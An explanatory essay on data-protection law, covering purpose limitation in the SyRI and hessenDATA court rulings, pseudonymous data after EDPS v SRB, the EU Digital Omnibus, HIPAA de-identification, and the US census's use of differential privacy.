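An American data broker can usually sell Marian Holt's address for uses unrelated to her reason for giving it. In the European Union, purpose limitation restricts such reuse by both companies and public bodies. A government can still pass a law that permits a new purpose, but the law may then be challenged for violating fundamental rights. Courts have decided two such challenges involving linked government files, one over a Dutch fraud detection system and the other over German police software. Both governments lost, though neither court banned record linkage.

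### When a new purpose is allowed

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars them from processing the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose can be compatible with the original one. For example, a water company that reads meters to bill its customers can probably also use the readings to look for leaks.

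The GDPR treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. For any other new purpose, Article 6(4) leaves three possibilities:

- The person consents.
- An EU or national law permits the reuse, and that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, such as preventing crime or running social security.
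- The organisation weighs five factors and concludes that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

The US Privacy Act's similar test binds federal agencies but not private companies.

### Water meters and benefit fraud

In 2005, before the GDPR existed, the Dutch government tried to detect benefit fraud from water use. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the project, called Waterproof, which covered people on social assistance in 65 municipalities and linked water companies' consumption figures to household records held by the regional water boards. High water use by someone who claims as a single person may mean they have an undeclared partner, while almost no use may mean the claimant lives elsewhere.

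Anna, an invented claimant, lives alone in Rotterdam. If her water company wanted to send her meter readings to the welfare office today, it would have to consider these five factors.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Anna's water readings |
|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Weak, because billing for water has nothing to do with benefits |
| Context in which the company collected the data | Anna needs running water, so she could hardly refuse, and she would not expect the welfare office to see her readings |
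| Nature of the data | Not specially protected like health data, but they reveal something about life in her home |
| Possible consequences | An investigation, loss of benefit or a demand for repayment |
| Safeguards | The company could send only extreme readings, under a code instead of her name |

The first four factors all count against the company to some degree. Good safeguards would reduce the harm, but they would not create a link between water bills and benefits. The reuse is therefore probably incompatible, and the government would need a law to permit it.

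The consequences are serious partly because water use is weak evidence of who lives somewhere. Suppose 3 per cent of 10,000 claimants misreport their household, and unusual readings flag 60 per cent of them along with 5 per cent of honest claimants. The welfare office would get 180 correct flags and 485 wrong ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong even if every reading were matched to the right person, because honest claimants can also have unusual readings, for example when a toilet leaks or they spend months caring for a sick parent.

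The Dutch data protection authority criticised the data linking in Waterproof. Investigators then linked data in a closed computer environment, known as the black box, until 2010. In 2014 an amended law gave the next version, SyRI, an explicit legal basis.

### How SyRI flagged people

SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system. Municipalities, the tax authority, two benefits agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could form an alliance and ask the social affairs minister to run it. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and whether someone had health insurance. The files also contained citizen service numbers, so agencies could join them without a language model or even a program like Splink. A run had four steps:

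1. A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency joined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It kept a key that could reverse this.
2. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, with more points for rarer ones, and a total above a cutoff produced a potential hit.
3. The foundation used the key to restore the identities behind the hits, and sent those people's data to analysts at the labour inspectorate.
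4. The analysts removed hits they thought were mistaken. The minister sent risk reports on the rest to the agencies, and could keep each report for two years.

The government's examples of warning signs included renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time. Giving more points to rare events is like giving more weight to rare surnames in record linkage, but the reasoning is weaker here because an unusual number of garages may have an innocent explanation.

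The codes gave some protection, but only to people the model did not flag, since the purpose was to identify the others. The analysts never received the names of unflagged people, and the foundation had to destroy its files within four weeks of sending on the hits. Because the foundation held the key, the coded records were still personal data. Whether coded records are personal data is harder to decide when a recipient has no key, as in the later EU case *EDPS v SRB*.

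The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. After 2015 it started five projects, in places such as Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam and Schalkwijk in Haarlem. SyRI did not check households in wealthy suburbs, even if their records had the same discrepancies. The claimants argued that this practice reinforces itself, because officials who look for fraud only in poor districts will find it only there and can then cite the results as a reason to search there again.

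### The ruling of February 2020

Several civil-rights groups sued in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference is provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society for a recognised aim, such as the country's economic wellbeing.

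The Hague District Court accepted several of the government's arguments. It agreed that there was a pressing need to fight fraud, which the government put at €153 million in social security and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare. These figures are for the amount of fraud, not how much SyRI could recover, but the court did not require advance proof that the system worked. It also found the law's stated purpose specific enough.

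The government lost because the safeguards were too weak. It kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. Someone like Anna could not contest a risk report without knowing how the model had produced it. She might not know the report existed, because nobody had to tell her unless she asked.

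Purpose limitation also contributed to this result, though less obviously. Each agency decided whether a project needed its data, and no independent body assessed the combined file beforehand. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". A stated purpose gives little protection if it covers benefit, tax and labour fraud together, because almost any file could help to find one of them.

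The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding because they violated Article 8, and did not decide whether they also violated the GDPR. It left in force section 64 of the same law, which lets the agencies share data to fight fraud without SyRI. It also declined to order the destruction of all the data collected. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

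In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data-sharing partnerships, which critics call "Super SyRI". It covers partnerships that deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime and people with complex care or safety problems. The law shows how a government that loses a case like the one over SyRI can continue to link files under a new law with different safeguards, though it does not simply restore SyRI's neighbourhood checks.

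### What hessenDATA searched

The GDPR does not apply when the police prevent or investigate crime, though a separate EU directive contains a similar rule on purpose limitation. The court therefore decided the German case under the constitutional right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say in how the state uses data about them.

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software for its police and named it hessenDATA. According to *Automated data analysis* (2023), a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), the platform automatically copied three police databases. One held law-enforcement records, another data for preventing future crimes, and the third the paperwork on every case, including traffic accidents. Officers could also search data from seized phones and lists of phones that had connected to a particular mast.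 A single request for such a list returned about 100,000 pieces of data.

Much of the difficulty came from the police case files, which also name witnesses. Someone who sees a car crash gives the police their name to help establish who was at fault, but in hessenDATA that name could appear in a search for links to organised crime. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the case files was "uninvolved", because being recorded there made a person involved, a view under which purpose limitation would exclude hardly anyone.

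The state wanted the software because investigations into the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that had committed a series of murders across Germany, had exposed how badly information moved between police systems. By the December 2022 hearing, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

### Reusing old data and creating new knowledge

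The Bundesverfassungsgericht first set out how police may reuse data they already hold. An authority may use information from one investigation as a lead in another if it is performing the same task and protecting the same interests. Officers investigating a burglary can therefore use a phone number they lawfully obtained while investigating another, without first showing a new danger.

If the purpose changes, a law must permit the reuse, and the judges ask whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the same data again, by equally intrusive means, for the new purpose. The data must also provide a specific lead. When one authority passes data to another, the purpose always counts as changed. Stricter rules apply to recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked computers, even when the purpose stays the same.

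These rules may not be enough when software analyses many files together. The judges observed that purpose limitation developed when people did most of the reading and linking, and the work involved limited what the police could learn. Justice Alito had made a similar point about GPS tracking in *Jones*. Software that combines a crash report, a list of phone contacts and some locations may reveal a person's movements and relationships, even though none of the files described them. The judges therefore treated such analysis as a separate interference that needs its own justification, even if the police may lawfully reuse every file in it.

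How strong that justification must be depends on how much the analysis could reveal.

| What the law allows | What must justify it |
|---|---|
| Analysis that could produce detailed profiles or cast suspicion on uninvolved people | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less intrusive analysis, with legal limits on data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
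| Searches that reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand | The ordinary rules of purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts that suggest what kind of incident may happen and who may be involved, and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. A reliable tip that a particular man is planning an attack next month could meet this test, unlike a general belief that burglaries increase in winter.

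Police may analyse data before such a danger exists only if the law restricts the analysis. Parliament must set the basic limits on data and methods, and must explicitly exclude self-learning systems. Hesse and Hamburg had done neither. Both states objected that their software could not do everything the wording allowed, but the judges assessed the laws by what they permitted. This makes sense because a software update can give the police new abilities without a new vote in parliament.

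On 16 February 2023 the court declared void Hamburg's power to analyse data for crime prevention, which Hamburg had never used. Hesse had relied on its equivalent power in about 12,000 of its 14,000 cases a year. The judges let Hesse continue using it until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only where police suspected that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. Officers had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone tapping and other intrusive surveillance. The ruling did not affect the power to analyse data to avert a danger, which accounted for the other 2,000 cases.

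### Police laws since the ruling

The ruling set out how parliaments could write a lawful power, and many of them then legislated. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation since 2023, with constitutional complaints already pending against two of the new laws. In October 2025, a committee of Baden-Württemberg's parliament recommended that state's law in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025).

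Hesse's revised law is back before the constitutional court. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, March 2026) objects to the law's vague wording and to how few limits it puts on methods. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil-rights organisation, has challenged Bavaria's law. No ruling in either case had been reported by late 2026.

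Critics of the new laws think parliaments have learned too little from the 2023 ruling. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026) argues that lawmakers could make the analysis much less intrusive by restricting which files go into it, but have seldom done so. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta, 2026) regards the permanent pool of data as a serious interference even before anyone searches it. The pool includes data on victims and witnesses, and the laws do not limit what may enter it or how long it stays. The 2023 ruling partly supports this argument, because the court counted the joining of separate data as part of the interference. The court did not decide whether a permanent pool needs its own justification.

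The federal government's bills would give similar powers of automated analysis to the federal criminal police and the Federal Police, according to *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach 2026). A related change to the criminal procedure code would let investigators use it too. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning 2026) criticises that proposal for its low thresholds and for not requiring a judge's approval. By the bills' first reading in July 2026, more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against them, according to *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack 2026). On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned.

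The EU's AI Act may add requirements. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk AI under that law.

### Labels, regulators and fines

Neither ruling is good evidence that purpose limitation works by itself. In the SyRI case, secrecy and the lack of independent review mattered more than purpose limitation. In the hessenDATA case, the judges did not decide whether Hesse had complied with purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

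The German hearing did show how easily police can neglect the rule. Software can apply purpose limits to a record only if a label shows where the record came from and how the police obtained it. State law required these labels, with broad exemptions, but everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling records. Labelling was not possible at all in the case files. Without labels, hessenDATA could not reliably distinguish a crash witness from a suspect, or a tapped phone call from an ordinary report. The witness would have had little chance to complain, because people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data.

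Regulators can act without waiting for a complaint. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a list of suspected fraudsters, partly because the tax authority had not properly defined the list's purpose in advance. Counts of GDPR fines usually group purpose limitation with other basic principles, so it is hard to tell how often regulators punish reusing data for incompatible purposes. When one public body fines another, the money stays within the government, so an order to stop using the data is probably a stronger deterrent.

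### Does the rule obstruct useful work?

Police officers complain that these limits leave them with outdated methods. Peglow, chairman of a German detectives' association, urged the states to legislate quickly after the 2023 ruling, saying his colleagues were still fighting criminal and terrorist networks as they had 20 years earlier. Baden-Württemberg, in a document published by its Landtag, describes analyses that would have been impossible without such software or would have taken hours or days longer, a delay that could be fatal in a kidnapping.

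A kidnapping is an identifiable danger to someone's life, so the 2023 ruling would allow even intrusive analysis. The ruling mainly restricts searches for suspicious patterns among people whom no specific facts connect to a danger. Such a search may be the only way to find the next terrorist group, as Hesse could argue, but without a suspect it also has the largest candidate pool and produces the most wrong leads for each right one.

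Dutch agencies can still check for fraud. The Hague District Court distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which judges had accepted the linking of limited data under objective criteria. A welfare office could compare its claimants with a list of people in paid work, tell the claimants about the check, and let them correct mistakes before it stopped a payment. This would miss some of the more complicated frauds that SyRI was meant to find, but it would be much easier for Anna to challenge.

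Researchers complain instead that the GDPR does not oblige anyone to give them data, even though it presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. An epidemiologist who wants to link employment histories to death records still needs a legal basis and the agreement of whoever holds the files, and an official may refuse because refusing is less risky. The best remedy is a clear law or a secure research service that lets scientists analyse linked records without learning names. Weakening purpose limitation for everyone would also help the epidemiologist, but it would let the welfare office use people's water-meter data.

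## EDPS v SRB: when the law treats a record as anonymous

Purpose limitation could stop Anna's water company from sending her meter readings to the welfare office, but only because the readings are personal data. The GDPR's other rules, including those on security and on people's right to see their own files, also cover only personal data. The holder of an anonymous record may sell it, publish it or join it to other files without considering these rules. A court therefore has to decide whether a record is personal before it can ask about purpose. In September 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed that the same record can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

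### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26 of its preamble, a person is identifiable if the data's holder or someone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. That likelihood depends on objective factors such as the cost and time of identification, given the technology available when someone uses the data and how that technology is developing.

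The Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this test in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer objected to German federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that internet providers assign to connections. The government couldn't identify visitors from their addresses, but their internet providers could. The Court held that an address was personal data for the government if the government could legally obtain the provider's information. German law appeared to allow this after a cyberattack, when the government could ask the authorities to get the visitor's name from the provider.

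The Court also said that identification is not reasonably likely when the law forbids it, or when it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in practice. The second condition resembles practical obscurity, because it leaves data unprotected on the assumption that nobody will do the work.

### The bank's shareholders and the consultancy

In June 2017 the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, and its shareholders and some creditors lost their money. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate them. SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) reports that the SRB invited their comments and passed some to Deloitte, a consultancy it had hired to assess how the bank's resolution had affected shareholders and creditors. The SRB had replaced the names with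 random codes that only it could match to the people who commented.

Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, upheld the complaints. It regarded the coded comments as personal data because the SRB still had the key. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled that decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

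The Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment on 4 September 2025. It made three main findings:

- An opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments were information about their authors.
- Coded data are not personal for everyone in every case. They can be anonymous for a recipient who cannot reverse the coding and cannot identify people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with other sources.
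- The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects it, and depends on what that organisation can do. The SRB could identify the authors, so the duty applied whatever Deloitte could do.

The third finding was enough to decide the appeal, so the Court did not rule on whether Deloitte could have identified the authors. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that this law and the GDPR define personal data identically.

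Data that are anonymous for one company may become personal if that company shares them with another that can reasonably identify the people they describe, as William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* explains.

### When identification gets cheaper

Suppose the city of Rotterdam asks 10,000 benefit claimants how its welfare office treats them. The city replaces their names with random codes and gives the answers to a consultancy. One claimant, Anna, writes that she closed her flower stall in 2021 and spends every winter in Portugal caring for her father. A patient investigator could probably identify her through business records, local news and her relatives' social media.

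The table compares the cost for an investigator and for an AI agent of trying to identify everyone in the file. The investigator's figures are assumptions, while the agent's are in line with the 2026 experiments on interviews and forum accounts.

| | Investigator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 3 hours | 4 minutes |
| Cost per person | €150 | €3 |
| Time for the whole file | 30,000 hours | 667 hours |
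| Cost for the whole file | €1.5 million | €30,000 |
| Cost per correct name, if 5% of attempts succeed | €3,000 | €60 |

The investigator would need about 16 years, but 100 agents working at once would finish in under seven hours. At the investigator's price, the consultancy could argue that identification takes disproportionate effort, as *Breyer* allows. That argument is much weaker at €3 a person, even though the file is the same. Slides from a 2026 conference session, *Pseudonymity and AI*, call the cost of re-identification "the new compliance metric".

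The main reason to treat the file as personal is the wording of Recital 26, which lists cost, time and technology as factors. In 2007, data protection authorities advised, based on similar wording, that an organisation planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether someone could identify people in the ninth year. The *SRB* ruling also supports treating the file as personal, because coding has to prevent identification through other sources as well as through the key. A random code hides Anna's name, but the detail about the flower stall could still identify her.

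If agents can name 500 of the 10,000 claimants, those 500 are identifiable even if the others are not. The consultancy can't separate their answers from the rest without first trying to identify everyone, so the practical course is to protect the whole file, even though the success rate is low.

The best counterargument is that people may not use a method even if it is cheap. The consultancy gains nothing from Anna's name, so in the model by Wan and colleagues it would not spend even €3 to find it. Its contract may also forbid it from trying to identify her. The National Law Review argues that if re-identification is merely theoretical, this should count in favour of allowing a transfer. *Breyer* gives some support, but it referred to identification prohibited by law, and a contract is easier to break unnoticed than a law.

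The law could also become too broad. If €3 is enough to make a record personal, little detailed writing about people will be anonymous, and organisations may see less point in removing names. But the GDPR already gives holders of pseudonymous data some relief. Replacing names with codes counts as a security measure, and a holder who cannot identify people doesn't have to find out who they are just to comply.

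Which side is right depends on who has the file. If the consultancy is bound by a strict contract and keeps the answers on a closed system without web access, it may be unlikely to identify anyone. But if the city publishes the same file, it can't choose the readers or bind them by contract. One of them may be Anna's former partner, who would willingly pay €3. A published file of this kind should therefore count as personal data.

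The test is harder to apply to files that organisations have already released. Suppose the city published similar answers in 2019, when it could reasonably regard them as anonymous. It can take down its own copy, but researchers and companies that downloaded the file may now hold personal data without realising it. They would need a legal basis for keeping it, and Anna would have no way of knowing whom to ask to delete it.

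### The regulators' draft guidelines

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, responded to the ruling with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), however, a contractor that handles data on a client's behalf has to assess anonymity from the client's perspective. If the Rotterdam consultancy only follows the city's instructions, Anna's answers are personal data for the consultancy too, because the city has the key.

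IAPP's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* describes two ways to make the assessment. An organisation can examine what each relevant holder can actually do, or it can ignore differences in their resources and accept a more cautious result. Language models strengthen the case for the cautious method. Ten years ago a large consultancy might have had skilled investigators that a small charity lacked, but now either can rent an AI agent for a few euros. They still differ in the other files they hold and the rules that apply to them.

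PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the draft would replace a test from 2014 and also addresses re-identification by inference. The public consultation ended on 30 October 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to settle the matter in legislation by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. One change would add to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify them.

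The first part largely follows the *SRB* ruling, but the second would weaken protection when data move between organisations. If the consultancy could not identify Anna, it could sell her answers to a data broker able to identify her and treat the sale as outside the GDPR. The broker would still have to comply with the GDPR, but it would already have the data.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that companies handling the same data in turn could reach different conclusions about whether the law applied. This is a real difficulty, but rejecting the proposal would not remove it, because the *SRB* ruling already allows such differences.

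Many businesses wanted a narrower definition. Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, sides with the proposal's opponents but acknowledges that it would have clarified which duties applied to each participant in a research consortium or an AI training project. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the new definition from its drafts, business groups complained. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the May draft deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including the definition.

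The Council then looked for a compromise. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed moving parts of Recital 26 into the binding text and asking the EDPB when coding effectively prevents others from identifying people. In June, Germany and seven other governments asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). A September draft moved further towards the Commission's position. According to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026), it stated that pseudonymous data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, but left the general definition unchanged.

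The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and accounts of it differ. White reports that it keeps the existing definition. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, says it contains a relative definition backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the definition only appears unchanged. All three can be right if the October text follows the September draft, with the old definition in one article and a narrower rule for coded data in another.

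None of this is law yet, so the existing GDPR and the *SRB* ruling still apply. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament should agree its own in February. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting Parliament's position, opposes any change to the definition of personal data.

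Another clause could make the definition less important to AI companies. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would generally let companies use personal data for AI without consent. If so, they would have less to gain from arguing that their training data were anonymous.

### The American list of 18 identifiers

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, data count as de-identified if a hospital has removed or coarsened the 18 listed identifiers and has no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the rest. HIPAA then no longer restricts their use. The test does not depend on how much it would cost to identify a patient.

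Better technology doesn't change that result. In 2012 the US health department advised that merely knowing about studies of re-identification methods does not give a hospital "actual knowledge". A hospital could therefore know about re-identification experiments with language models and still rely on the list. If Marian Holt's doctor had noted that she was a payroll clerk, that she had twin daughters and that her house had flooded, the hospital could normally keep those details as long as it removed the names, places and dates.

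The fixed list lets a hospital check its compliance without guessing what an attacker might pay, and it lets a researcher rely on the data keeping their status next year. It works fairly well for short tables but much less well for free text, because the officials who wrote it in 2000 could not have expected a program to read thousands of medical notes and search the web for each patient.

HIPAA has a second method, under which an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. The expert can take new technology into account, much as Recital 26 requires. But the hospital may choose either method, so it can use the list to release notes that an expert would refuse to certify.

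## The 2020 US census: differential privacy in use

HIPAA's list covers records about individual patients, whereas census offices mostly publish tables of totals, such as the number of women over 80 in each street. The US Census Bureau tested its own 2010 tables and concluded that an outsider could use them to rebuild many of the individual records, even though the tables add people together. It therefore protected the 2020 census with differential privacy, which adds random noise under a strict mathematical rule. Some demographers thought the bureau had exaggerated the danger. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned noise from all new census statistics.

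### Rebuilding three people from a table

Suppose three people live on a block and a census office publishes the figures below. As a precaution, it withholds any average age that would describe only one person.

| Group | People | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 | 44 |
| Women | 2 | 51 |
| Men | 1 | withheld |
| Black residents | 2 | 24 |
| White residents | 1 | withheld |

The three residents' ages add up to 132 and the two women's ages to 102, so the man is 30. The Black residents' ages add up to 48, so the white resident is 84 and must be one of the women. The other woman is 18, and she and the man are Black.

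These three records have no names, but a data broker may list the block's residents by name, sex and birth date. Each person on the list matches only one record, so the broker can add the race each person reported to the census. Census tables also cover family relationships, which might reveal a same-sex couple or a tenant with more children than the lease allows.

Real census tables mostly give counts by age band instead of averages, but each published number is still an equation that the original records must satisfy. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. With that many equations, ordinary optimisation software can search for records that fit, without a language model. Destroying the original records would not prevent this. The National Academies give the example of a small town that publishes its level of a pollutant produced only by cars.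 Someone who knew how much every resident but one had driven could use the figure to work out how much the last person had driven.

### What the bureau found in the 2010 data

John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, reported the results of the bureau's test in a sworn declaration in April 2021. News reports often quote only one of the figures, although the figures measure different things.

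| Result | People | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt | 309 million | 100% |
| Rebuilt records that agreed exactly with a confidential record on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity | 144 million | 46% |
| The same, allowing an error of one year in age | 219 million | 71% |
| Rebuilt records matched to a name in commercial files | 138 million | 45% |
| Name matches that the bureau confirmed as correct | 52 million | 17% |

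The program produces a record for every person in the tables whether or not the details are right, so the first row is not evidence of danger. The last two rows give a precision of 38 per cent, which means an outsider would have put the wrong name on nearly two records in three. Only the bureau could tell which names were right. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) cites the 52 million correct matches as the reason for the change of method, but omits the 86 million wrong ones.

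Better commercial files would produce more correct matches. With an accurate list of names and addresses, the bureau's researchers could confirm 179 million matches, about 58 per cent of the population.

A later study, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), reconstructed records from 34 published tables, with ages grouped into 38 bands. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables, so an attacker could be certain of those records from the published figures alone.

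### Would guessing have worked as well?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the bureau's experiment had no control group. A crowded block is likely to include a 40-year-old woman, so an invented record for one will often match a real record by chance.

Ruggles and Van Riper measured how often chance alone would produce a match by filling simulated blocks with people of random age and sex. About 53 per cent of these invented people matched somebody on the block. They then gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, which would be right about 78 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 41 per cent, not far below the 46 per cent that the bureau had achieved by solving billions of equations. They concluded that the bureau's experiment had not shown a credible threat to confidentiality.

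In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. The bureau based its result on only one of them, so another could contradict it.

The 2023 study answers Muralidhar's objection only for the blocks with a single solution, which contain less than a third of the population. It also answers part of Ruggles and Van Riper's argument. Guessing the most common race on a block always fails for people of any other race. In the blocks with one solution, Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million people who were easy to single out and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block. An attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy, far better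 than by guessing.

The National Academies distinguish between inferring something from facts about a group and revealing something from a person's own data, which helps to separate the two sides' claims. If a medical study shows that a gene raises the risk of an illness, people can infer something about Bob, who has published his genes, even if he was not in the study. If the study reveals that Alice, who took part, has the illness, it has breached her privacy, because nobody could have learned this without her data. Most of the matches that Ruggles and Van Riper reproduced by chance are like Bob's case, while the 3.4 million are like Alice's because their own census answers exposed them.

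Ruggles and Van Riper were therefore right that the 46 per cent figure proved little, but the tables did expose some people, as the bureau said. The clearest evidence of this covers about 1 per cent of the population. Many of them would suffer little harm, because neighbours and data brokers often already know a person's race. The harm could be greater for someone whose census answers about their household differ from what they have told a landlord or an employer.

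### Epsilon

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about Alice because she took part. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published the definition in 2006. Let *M* be a program that turns confidential data into published figures. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

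Including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The program adds random noise, so its results vary. A smaller ε (epsilon) requires more noise and gives more protection.

Suppose seven people on Marian Holt's block are over 80. The program can add noise from a Laplace distribution, in which an error of size *x* has the probability density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|*x*|)

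If one of the seven had not answered the census, the true count would be six. With ε at 1, the density at a published value of 8 is 0.184 if the true count is seven and 0.068 if it is six. The ratio between them is e, or about 2.72, the largest the definition allows for this ε. Someone who sees the 8 has slightly better grounds for thinking that there are seven such residents rather than six, but can't be at all sure.

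| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the probability of any result | 2.72 times | 1.11 times |
| Range that contains the published figure 95% of the time | 4 to 10 | −23 to 37 |
| Chance that the published figure is negative | 0.05% | 25% |
| Highest level to which a 50% suspicion about one person can rise | 73% | 52.5% |

At 0.1 the count for a single block is useless, though the same amount of noise would hardly matter in a count of 70,000.

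The protection also weakens with each table. If an office publishes 100 tables that all include Marian, each with an ε of 0.1, the total ε can be as high as 10. For example, if all 100 tables give the same count of seven, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 14, but the average of the 100 figures has a standard deviation of only 1.4, so a reader can recover the count fairly well. An office therefore has to set a total ε, called the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among its tables. The ε values for counts of separate blocks don't add up in this way, because Marian lives on only one block.

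The limit holds whatever other files an attacker has and however good their software is. Removing names or rewriting text, by contrast, may stop working when somebody releases a new database or a better model. However, the strength of the limit depends on the ε that the office chooses.

### How the 2020 system worked

Adding separate noise to every block would have ruined the figures for larger areas. In a county of 5,000 blocks, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 in each would give the county total a standard deviation of about 100. The bureau avoided this by working from the top down:

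1. It counted people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and voting age for the nation, each state, county, tract, block group and block, and added noise to the counts at every level.
2. It adjusted the national figures to remove fractions and negative numbers.
3. It divided the national figures among the states, using the noisy state counts as a guide and making the results add up to the national figures.
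4. It repeated this for counties within states and so on, down to the blocks.

The bureau kept each state's total population exact, because that total determines how many seats the state has in the House of Representatives. It also made no changes to the number of homes on each block or the number of institutions of each type, such as prisons and college dormitories.

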